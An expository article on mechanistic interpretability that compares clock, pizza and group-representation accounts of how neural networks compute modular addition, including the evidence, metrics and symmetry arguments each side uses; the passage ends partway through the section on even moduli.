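# Networks that compute the same function with different internal algorithms

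## The task, the networks and the question

Mergesort and quicksort are two standard programs for putting a list in order. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, moves everything smaller to its left and everything larger to its right, and repeats this on each side. Given the list 5, 2, 9, both programs return 2, 5, 9, and they agree on every other list too. They compute the same function (the mapping from inputs to answers) with different algorithms (the sequences of steps that lead from input to answer).

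Neural networks raise the same issue, except that nobody wrote the steps down. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs are right. Two networks can give the same answer to every input, and researchers have to work out from the weights whether both compute the answer in the same way. The best-studied case is modular addition, a simple arithmetic operation. Several teams have analyzed networks that perform it, and they disagree about what they found.

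The line between algorithms is blurred even for ordinary programs. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) places algorithms on a level between programs and functions. If Ann and Bob each write a mergesort, there are two programs but one algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, object that people can reasonably disagree about which programs share an algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the choice subjective. At one extreme every program is its own algorithm, and at the other all programs that compute the same function share one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, apply the point to neural networks, using the example of breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting a point's neighbours, then their neighbours, and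 so on. One programmer may store the points waiting to be visited in a linked list and another in a queue, but most people would still call it one algorithm.

### Modular addition and the networks that learn it

Modular addition adds two whole numbers, a and b, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed whole number p. On a clock face, where p = 12, ten plus three makes one. Each input runs from 0 to p − 1, so there are p² pairs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used p = 113, which gives 12,769.

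A researcher can therefore run a network on every possible input and check all p² answers. Comparing the answers of two networks in this way shows whether they compute the same function, which no general procedure can decide for two arbitrary programs. Here, "the same function" means only that the networks give the same answers. The scores they produce before answering can still differ.

The network itself is small. It begins with an embedding, a learned list of numbers (a vector) for each input symbol; the vectors of Nanda and colleagues have 128 entries. Some versions then pass the vectors for a and b, written E<sub>a</sub> and E<sub>b</sub>, through an attention layer, which mixes them. With constant attention the mixing proportions never change, so the layer in effect adds the two vectors. With learned attention the proportions depend on the inputs, which allows the network to multiply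 quantities from a by quantities from b. Next comes a layer of hidden neurons, 512 of them in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of what reaches it and applies a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers by zero. The last step turns the neurons' outputs into logits, one score for each candidate answer, and the highest score wins. Without attention, the whole calculation is

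$$h_j = \max(0,\; u_j \cdot E_a + v_j \cdot E_b + k_j), \qquad Q_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, h_j$$

where h<sub>j</sub> is the output of hidden neuron j, u<sub>j</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> are its incoming weights, k<sub>j</sub> is a constant, w<sub>cj</sub> is its outgoing weight to answer c, and Q<sub>c</sub> is the logit of that answer.

This version needs the ReLU. Without it, every logit would be the sum of a term that depends only on a and a term that depends only on b. The logits of the correct answers, summed over all p² pairs, would then equal the summed logits of the answers that are one too high, because each value of a is paired with each candidate answer exactly once in both sums, and so is each value of b. The correct answer therefore could not have the higher logit on every pair. Any network that solves the task has to do more than add a term for a to a term for b, and the teams disagree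 mainly about how trained networks do this.

Network designs vary a little between papers. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) dropped the attention layer in their main experiments and gave a and b separate embeddings. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared four designs: one with learned attention, one with constant attention, and two without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that places them side by side.

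Training starts from random weights. The seed is the number that fixes those starting weights and the order of the training data, so changing the seed gives a fresh run of the same experiment. Hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses beforehand, such as the number of hidden neurons or the size of each training step. An important one here is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if the training error keeps pushing it up. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest. Their networks showed grokking, meaning that they fitted the training pairs early but reached nearly 100% accuracy on the unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar restraint.

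### Features, circuits and interventions

Much of the vocabulary for describing the inside of a network comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images. A feature is a quantity that a network computes and stores in its activations, the outputs of its neurons for a given input. One example is a number that is high when part of an image contains a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of neurons or attention heads, with the weights joining them, that carries out an identifiable step or task. *Zoom In* describes a curve circuit in which a curve detector has strong positive weights from simpler detectors in the layer before, and these weights lie along the shape of the curve.

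*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many possible circuits implement any given algorithm, so showing that two circuits differ does not establish that their algorithms differ.

A quantity found in a network's activations may play no part in the answer. To find out whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention. They change something inside the network, leave the rest alone and see what happens to the output. The crudest kind is ablation, which deletes a component. The networks of Nanda and colleagues place the numbers 0 to 112 on several circles. Each circle has its own frequency, which is how many times the numbers wind round it. In their main network, the embedding carried appreciable weight at six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. Performance dropped to chance when the researchers ablated the frequencies in use,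 and improved slightly when they ablated all the others.

### Differences that do not count

Some differences between two sets of weights mean nothing at all. List the hidden neurons in another order, let each keep its incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes exactly what it did before, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of d neurons has d! such orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes; for 512 neurons that number has 1,167 digits. Rescaling is just as harmless. Double everything that comes into a ReLU neuron, including its constant, and halve everything that goes out. Since max(0, 2x) is 2 · max(0, x), the two changes cancel. (This works for ReLU and its close relatives. It fails for smoother operations such as tanh.)

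Grillo and Montúfar (2026) call reordering and rescaling the trivial symmetries in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Neither counts as a change of algorithm, because every neuron still responds to the same inputs and contributes the same amount to the output. Only its position in the list and its scale have changed, much as Bob's mergesort may use different variable names from Ann's. Weight decay tends to fix the scale, since it favours incoming and outgoing weights of similar size, but it does not determine the order.

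One can also split a neuron into two copies that divide its outgoing weights between them, or add a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, without changing the network's function. These changes can still make comparisons between networks misleading. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) compared networks by a standard measure, the table of how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs. They found that two networks with exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables. Different activations are therefore weak evidence of a different algorithm.

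Grillo and Montúfar proved that every ReLU design with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings where the function fixes the weights up to reordering and rescaling. This result does not carry over to modular addition, because it concerns the function on all real-valued inputs, while the arithmetic task fixes the answers only at p² points and leaves everything between them free. Two networks that give the same answers on the task therefore need not be the same network with its weights reordered and rescaled.

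The smallest case makes this concrete. With p = 2, modular addition is the logical operation XOR, whose answer is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons are enough, and here are two ways to use them, with the output read directly as the answer:

$$\max(0,\,a-b) + \max(0,\,b-a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,\,a+b) - 2\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

The formula on the left measures the distance between the inputs. The one on the right adds them and then corrects the total when both are 1. Both give the right answer on all four pairs. At a = b = ½, which is not an input in the task, the left formula gives 0 and the right one gives 1, so reordering or rescaling cannot turn one into the other. Training alone can also produce different solutions. Starting from random weights, Theiss and colleagues obtained six distinct two-neuron networks that solve XOR. These fall into two families,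 and the similarity tables of networks from different families are nearly uncorrelated.

Most cases are harder to judge than this one. Two networks might be alike except that one winds the numbers round its circle three times and the other seventeen times. Reordering and rescaling cannot remove that difference, but it is far from obvious that the networks use different algorithms.

### The universality hypothesis

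The wider question predates the work on arithmetic. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks of the same design from different random starts, and all four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary, the team matched each neuron in one network to the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most closely over thousands of images. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 for the worst pairs to nearly 1 for the best. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, but that some rarer features in one network have no counterpart in another.

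Olah and colleagues turned this idea into a general claim, now known as the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks with different designs. They also noted that correlation alone could mislead, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active together despite being different features. They admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. If the claim held in its strongest sense, they hoped researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features once and reuse it. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

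Chughtai and colleagues split the hypothesis in two. Strong universality is the claim that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they follow common principles but differ, somewhat arbitrarily, in which features and circuits they use. The difference matters in practice because, under weak universality, a researcher who fully understands one network still does not know which features and circuits the next one uses. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues consider it still unresolved which claim holds for large language models.

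Modular addition is a simple task, but researchers disagree about whether networks trained on it learn different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues hold that networks trained on the same data can learn qualitatively different algorithms, including two they call the clock and the pizza. Chughtai and colleagues hold that all the networks follow one general method, which can be carried out by a family of circuits, and that chance largely decides which of these circuits a given network learns. McCracken and colleagues, and later Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, hold that the supposedly different networks implement a single algorithm, which earlier work had described at too low a level.

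The dispute is also relevant to ontologies, the sets of concepts or variables that systems use to represent the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis and the Platonic representation hypothesis each propose, in some form, that separately trained systems converge on one ontology. If so, a researcher who has found a concept in one system has a fair idea of what to look for in the next. Otherwise, researchers may have to work out each new system's concepts separately, even when its answers exactly match those of the last one.

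## The case that networks learn different algorithms: clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues base their case for different algorithms on two ways of combining the inputs a and b. The clock algorithm multiplies quantities from a by quantities from b, which adds angles, as the hand of a clock does. The pizza algorithm uses slices of the disc inside the clock face and never multiplies those quantities together. Nanda and colleagues had found the clock algorithm in a trained network earlier in 2023 and called it Fourier multiplication. Researchers still cite the two algorithms as evidence that one task can have several solutions, most recently in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication.

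### Numbers on a circle

Both algorithms begin with the same embedding. For a frequency k, let w stand for the angle 2πk/p. The network places the number a at the point

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$$

and b likewise. On an ordinary clock face p is 12 and k is 1, so each number sits 30° further round than the one before. With k = 5 the step is 150°, and the numbers wind round five times before 12 lands on 0 again. Either way, p steps make a whole number of turns, so a + b and its remainder after division by p fall on the same point. The circle takes care of the remainder for free. What is left is to get from the points for a and b to the point for a + b.

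A network has several circles, which lie in different directions of the embedding space. Each circle produces a score for every candidate answer, and an answer's final logit is the sum of its scores.

### The clock algorithm

A network has the coordinates of the two points but not their angles, so it cannot simply add the angles. The addition formulas of trigonometry get round this:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

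$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Every term on the right multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Once the network has these products, the rest is weighted sums. It scores a candidate answer c by taking the dot product of the new point with the point for c:

$$Q_c^{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c, though sometimes only slightly. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, where p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores puts it far below the right answer. Only the right answer scores close to the maximum on all five of the network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

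The products come partly from attention, which here mixed the two vectors with a weight on a close to ½ + C(a) − C(b), where C is a wave of a single frequency. If V(a) and V(b) are the vectors that attention passes on, the output is

$$\left(\tfrac12 + C(a) - C(b)\right)V(a) + \left(\tfrac12 - C(a) + C(b)\right)V(b)$$

Multiplied out, this contains the terms −C(b)V(a) and −C(a)V(b), which are waves in one input times waves in the other. An attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies that each do their own mixing. One of this network's four heads produced such products at frequency 35, another produced them at frequency 52, and the other two mostly amplified the embedding. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore have come largely from the ReLU layer, and Nanda and colleagues did not work out how it produced them.

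Their evidence that the network follows the clock formula is nonetheless strong. The weights from the hidden neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their overall size. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained more than 93% of the variance in the neurons' combined output. The researchers then replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of five clock formulas. The error on unseen pairs fell to a fifth of its original value, so the parts of the logits that the formula leaves out had slightly hurt performance. Four more seeds gave the same result, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

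### The pizza algorithm

With constant attention, no products of a and b reach the ReLU layer. Zhong and colleagues found that networks of this design work from the midpoint of the two points instead. The standard formulas for a sum of two cosines and a sum of two sines give

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum a + b. The factor in front depends only on the difference a − b, and its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the pairs 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 11 and 6 all add to 5, and their midpoints lie on the line from half past two to half past eight. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc.

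The network still has to turn the line into an answer. The direction is only half the angle that belongs to the answer, so it needs doubling. The factor in front can also be negative, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems. Write t for w(a + b)/2, take the absolute values of the midpoint's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and subtract:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\big(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\big) \;\approx\; \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos 2t$$

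Since 2t is w(a + b), this is the cosine that the clock computes by multiplying, apart from the factor in front. The approximation is decent. Because cos 2t = (|cos t| − |sin t|)(|cos t| + |sin t|), the difference of absolute values is cos 2t divided by a number between 1 and 1.41, so it always has the right sign. It is never off by more than 0.17. The same subtraction on axes turned by 45° gives sin 2t. A ReLU layer can build each absolute value from two neurons, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

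A dot product with the point for c then gives the pizza logit:

$$Q_c^{\text{pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the clock logit times a factor that does not depend on c. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. If they lie exactly opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and there is no direction left to read. (For odd p no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close.)

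Zhong and colleagues also proved that any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so the factor does not depend on this particular procedure. They therefore identified the pizza algorithm by this factor in the logits rather than by the exact wiring.

### An example with p = 11

If a = 2 and b = 7, the answer is 9. At frequency 1 each step is 32.7°, which puts 2 at 65.5° and 7 at 229.1°. The clock adds these angles to get 294.5°, the position of 9. In coordinates, the points are (0.42, 0.91) and (−0.65, −0.76), and the multiplication formulas turn them into (0.42, −0.91).

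The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, (−0.12, 0.08). Its direction is 147.3°, half of 294.5° as expected, but it lies only 0.14 from the centre because 2 and 7 are almost opposite each other. At frequency 2 the step is 65.5°, which puts 2 at 130.9° and 7, after more than a full turn, at 98.2°. They are neighbours on this circle, so their midpoint lies 0.96 from the centre.

| Method | Logit of 9 | Highest wrong logit |
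|---|---|---|
| Clock, frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 (answers 8 and 10) |
| Pizza, frequency 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 (answers 8 and 10) |
| Pizza, frequency 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 (answers 3 and 4) |
| Pizza, both frequencies added | 1.10 | 0.67 (answers 3 and 4) |

At frequency 1 the right answer leads by only 0.02, so a small error elsewhere in the network could put a wrong answer ahead. Frequency 2 is weak on other pairs. For numbers three apart, such as 2 and 5, its factor is 0.14, compared with 0.65 for frequency 1. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, each covering pairs on which another is weak. Clock networks also use several circles, but because no pair of inputs is harder for them than another, the extra circles serve only to lower the scores of wrong answers that are close to 1.

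### The evidence from two trained networks

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer networks with p = 59. Model A, with constant attention, is their pizza network, and Model B, with learned attention, is their clock network. A later sentence in the paper swaps the two labels by mistake, and the error remains in the conference version. Zhong and colleagues released the trained weights for both models. McCracken and colleagues later used Model A, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used both models, to argue that there is only one algorithm.

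One of their two measures concerns gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to E<sub>a</sub> is a list of how strongly the logit reacts to a small change in each entry of E<sub>a</sub>. Gradient symmetricity compares this list with the one for E<sub>b</sub>:

$$s_g = \text{average over } (a,b,c) \text{ of } \operatorname{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_c}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_c}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

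Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average runs over 100 random choices of a, b and c. In a pizza, the output depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so the gradients are identical. In a clock, the gradients point at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), which generally differ. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

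The score for Model A is weak evidence about its algorithm. Constant attention adds the two vectors before the ReLU layer, so almost any algorithm in such a network would have symmetric gradients. The one exception comes from a skip connection that carries b's vector past the attention layer. The score for Model B shows that the order of the inputs matters inside it, but differs from the score of a pure clock, whose similarity for each pair is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero. Zhong and colleagues use gradient symmetricity only to rule out the clock, and rely on their other measure to identify a pizza.

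That measure is distance irrelevance. Let L be the logit of the correct answer for a pair of inputs. Then

$$q = \frac{\text{average, over all } d, \text{ of the spread of } L \text{ among pairs with } a-b=d}{\text{spread of } L \text{ among all pairs}}$$

where spread means standard deviation. If L depends only on the difference between the inputs, as in a pizza, q is 0. If the difference has no bearing on L, q is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Typical pizzas fall below 0.4 and typical clocks above it. There is an oddity at the clock end of the scale, because a perfect clock gives every correct answer the same logit and q becomes zero divided by zero. The 0.85 therefore describes how Model B's departures from the clock formula are distributed. It does not show how well the formula fits.

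Circle isolation is a more direct test because it intervenes in the network. Principal component analysis finds and ranks the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In both models, the leading directions of the embedding come in pairs, and the embeddings form a circle in each pair. Zhong and colleagues ran each network with only some of these directions kept. With one circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero at particular differences between a and b, as expected from the pizza factor. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not vary with the difference.

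They also compared the logits of Model A, one circle at a time, with both formulas. For its three main circles (frequencies 17, 3 and 44), the pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance across all 205,379 logits, and the clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. The two formulas differ only by a factor, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the logits followed the pizza formula perfectly. Its lower 75% fit is therefore not partial support for the clock.

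Each main circle in Model A also had a companion with twice its frequency. On the companion circle the midpoint already points along w(a + b), so no doubling is needed. Its distance from the centre is governed by cos(w(a − b)), which is negative when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the main circle. Reversing the sign gives the score

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This raises the right answer's logit on the pairs where the main circle is weak and lowers it when a and b are close together, where the main circle already gives the right answer a wide margin. With the companions isolated, the formula explained about 97% of the variance of the logits. Removing the companions from the finished network lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. The paper also gives 99.7% as the accuracy of the three main circles, and does not reconcile this with the 91.4% from circle isolation.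 In a separate run, stopped after 600 passes through the data, removing a companion lowered accuracy by almost two percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suspect that companions form early to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses and that weight decay then shrinks the companions.

Because two networks are a small sample, the researchers trained many more, with attention ranging from constant to fully learned. Most of those with circular embeddings had either asymmetric gradients or logits that depended on distance, and the type varied with the strength of attention and the width of the network. The researchers suggest that some networks in between may be hybrids, with a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. After several attempts, they also obtained a very wide network with fully learned attention that had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.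 This is the most telling case, because the network fitted their definition of a pizza even though nothing in its design forced the gradients to be symmetric and it could have used attention to multiply. The result answers much of the worry that the measures only detect which kind of attention the researchers built in.

### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

The recipe with two absolute values is an idealization. Zhong and colleagues examined one trained network without attention and found 44 hidden neurons used for a single circle, with no obvious pattern in their weights. When they fed in the point (cos t, sin t), the combined output of the neurons was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), so the layer was doubling the angle. They established this by testing inputs and could not explain why those weights had that effect.

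Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave an explanation in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained networks with constant attention on p = 59 and found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Each neuron's input is a wave, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), times the distance factor, and its weight to answer c is another wave, cos(wc + ψ). The phase shifts φ and ψ differ from neuron to neuron. In the main network, ψ was almost exactly twice φ (the straight-line fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect). The values of φ covered the whole circle but were not evenly spaced. The gaps at one frequency averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, roughly what random scatter would give.

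Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its overall weight gives the width, and the product of its output and its wave in c gives the height. With enough neurons the sum approaches an integral, which has an exact value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0,\ \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

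Substituting u = φ + w(a + b)/2 confirms this. The second cosine becomes cos(2u − w(a + b − c)), and when it is expanded, the sine part cancels because the rest of the expression is symmetric in u. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock logit, times the integral of cos u · cos 2u from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. The distance factor in front makes it the pizza logit. If that factor is negative, the ReLU keeps the other half of the wave and the integral is the same. The output phase has to be twice the input phase so that the wave in c combines with the doubled angle.

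For the four frequencies of the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Anyone can measure this error by running all 3,481 input pairs, so Yip and colleagues also used the explanation to calculate an upper limit on it from the weights alone, with an amount of work that grows only linearly with the number of neurons and inputs. The limits were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, which is at least ten times the true error but below the 100% that an explanation with no content would achieve. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. Those 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the integration errors were below 0.1 on 82% of them.

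When Yip and colleagues fitted the complete logits of their main network to the two formulas, the clock formula fit better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. This was puzzling because the network had constant attention and nothing that could multiply its inputs before the ReLU. To find the cause, they split the ReLU into two parts, using max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The absolute-value part fit the pizza formula better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock formula. The difference came from weaker waves in the neurons' inputs, at twice each neuron's main frequency. These waves add a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), the same formula that Zhong and colleagues had found for the companion circles.

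Fourier analysis shows how this can turn a pizza's logits into something close to a clock's. Let x be w(a − b)/2. The pizza factor |cos x| is roughly 0.64 + 0.42 cos 2x, and cos 2x is cos(w(a − b)). If the companion term subtracts 0.42 cos 2x, the factor ranges from 0.42 to 0.72 instead of from 0 to 1. This removes most of the logits' dependence on a − b, so they resemble a clock's even though attention never multiplied a by b.

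This weakens the claim that the factor in the logits identifies the pizza algorithm. The networks of Yip and colleagues average two vectors and apply a ReLU, as the pizza algorithm does, yet their complete logits look like those of a clock. Model A is a clearer example of a pizza, because its complete logits did depend heavily on distance. The training settings may explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues used 0.01, which would fit the idea that strong weight decay shrinks the companions. Whatever the cause, the shape of the logits is not enough to determine which algorithm a network uses.

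### Networks without circular embeddings

The clock and the pizza both need circles, and most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not pass their test for having them. The test works on the first four principal components of the embedding. Each component assigns one value to every number from 0 to p − 1. If v<sub>j</sub> is the value for the number j, the component's score is

$$\max_k\ \frac{2}{p\sum_j v_j^2}\,\left|\sum_j v_j\, e^{2\pi i jk/p}\right|^2$$

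which is 1 for a pure wave of a single frequency and lower for anything else. Circularity is the average score of the four components. Models A and B both came out around 99.8%, and the team counted a network as circular from 99.5% upwards.

Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers met that standard, as did 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. The others had learned the task just as well, but some of their embeddings lay along a line and others traced looping figures in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues list "non-circular" as a third type of solution, after the clock and the pizza, but they do not describe its steps. They filtered these networks out of their main comparison, so their classification into clocks and pizzas applies only to the minority that met the standard.

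If the rest use other algorithms, networks learn a much greater variety than the clock and the pizza. The test may also be too strict. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), another study of modular addition, found that principal components only loosely approximate the circles in an embedding, and that a Fourier transform, which sorts the embedding by frequency, shows them more clearly. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. Two circles of equal size rank equally, so the analysis may return components that mix their frequencies. A mixed component is not a pure wave, so a network could fail the test even if its embedding consisted entirely of circles. Plotting a wave of one frequency against a wave of another also produces looping figures much like the ones Zhong and colleagues saw.

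Zhong and colleagues also trained networks without attention that place the vectors for a and b side by side instead of adding them. These networks were more often non-circular. The logits of their correct answers depended very little on the distance between the inputs, as in a clock, even though the networks had no attention with which to multiply. When they isolated single circles, the pattern of the logits resembled a clock's but did not match it. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work as well.

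## The case for one family of algorithms whose members vary by chance

Chughtai and colleagues agree that trained networks differ, but they think the differences don't amount to different algorithms. Networks trained on modular addition, for example, use different frequencies but apply the same steps to them. The researchers reached this view by studying a wider class of tasks, of which modular addition is the simplest.

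### Groups and group representations

Three objects at positions 1, 2 and 3 can be rearranged in six ways, called permutations: leaving them alone, swapping two of them (three ways), or moving all three round in a circle (one way in each direction). Doing one permutation after another always gives one of the same six, but which one can depend on the order. Suppose r moves the object at 1 to 2, the one at 2 to 3 and the one at 3 to 1, and s swaps the objects at 2 and 3. Doing s and then r swaps the objects at 1 and 2, whereas doing r and then s swaps those at 1 and 3.

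The six permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. One member, the identity, changes nothing. Every member has an inverse that undoes it, and the placement of brackets in a longer combination does not affect the result. The numbers 0 to p − 1 also form a group under modular addition, the cyclic group C<sub>p</sub>, in which 0 is the identity and p − a undoes a. In the general task, a network takes two members a and b and predicts their combination ab. For permutations, ab means applying b first and then a.

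A group representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every member g in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), so that multiplying matrices does the work of combining members. For three objects, a triangle supplies one. Let the three positions be the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with position 1 on the horizontal axis. Then r is a rotation by 120° and s is a reflection in that axis:

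$$\rho(r)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(r)\rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The product is the reflection that exchanges corners 1 and 2, which is what rs does to the objects.

These 2 × 2 matrices are the standard group representation for three objects. A cruder one, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The trivial one assigns 1 to everything, so it carries no information. All three are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller, independent blocks. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates do split, because shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates. The University of Alberta's *An example* shows that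 they consist of the trivial representation and the standard one. Every group representation of a finite group is a combination of irreducible ones, and each finite group has only a limited number of these.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Mathematicians call the list of traces the character of the group representation. The triangle's traces are 2 for the identity, 0 for each of the three swaps and −1 for each of the two rotations. Turning the axes changes the entries of the matrices but not their traces, so MIT's *Summary of February 17 class* recommends using the trace to tell group representations apart.

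### Composition by matrices

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose has three steps. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and then scores each candidate answer c by a trace:

$$Q_c=\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$$

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and the trace of the identity matrix is its number of rows, d. No other candidate can score higher. Repeating any member of a finite group enough times gives the identity, so its matrix cannot keep stretching or shrinking anything, and each of its d eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales certain directions) has size 1. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it reaches d only if they all equal 1, which makes the matrix the identity matrix.

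Suppose a is r and b is s, so the answer is the swap of 1 and 2. The six candidates then get the following scores.

| Candidate c | Standard (2 × 2) | Sign | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 2 (right) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave alone | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rotate one way | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rotate the other way | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign alone cannot pick out the answer, because it gives the same number to different permutations, such as the three swaps, and no scoring rule can then tell them apart. The standard matrices differ for all six permutations (mathematicians call such a group representation faithful), so they are enough by themselves. Adding the sign still helps, because it raises the right answer's lead over the runner-up from 2 to 3.

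Only the second step is hard for a network, because it multiplies quantities from a by quantities from b, as in the clock algorithm. The first step looks up learned vectors in a table. The third is a weighted sum, because the trace of a product of two matrices is a sum of products of their entries, and the output weights can store the entries of ρ(c⁻¹).

### Modular addition as a special case

For the cyclic group C<sub>p</sub>, each frequency k gives a group representation by rotations. With w = 2πk/p as before,

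$$\rho(a)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa & -\sin wa\\ \sin wa & \cos wa\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{tr}\rho(a+b-c)=2\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Multiplying two such matrices reproduces the trigonometric addition formulas, and the trace is twice the clock logit. The clock is therefore the same algorithm applied to one kind of group. Frequencies k and p − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so there are 56 distinct frequencies when p = 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five of them.

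When p is even, some frequencies are no longer sufficient on their own. For p = 118, an even frequency places a and a + 59 at the same point on the circle, so that frequency alone cannot distinguish them. There is also a sign, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

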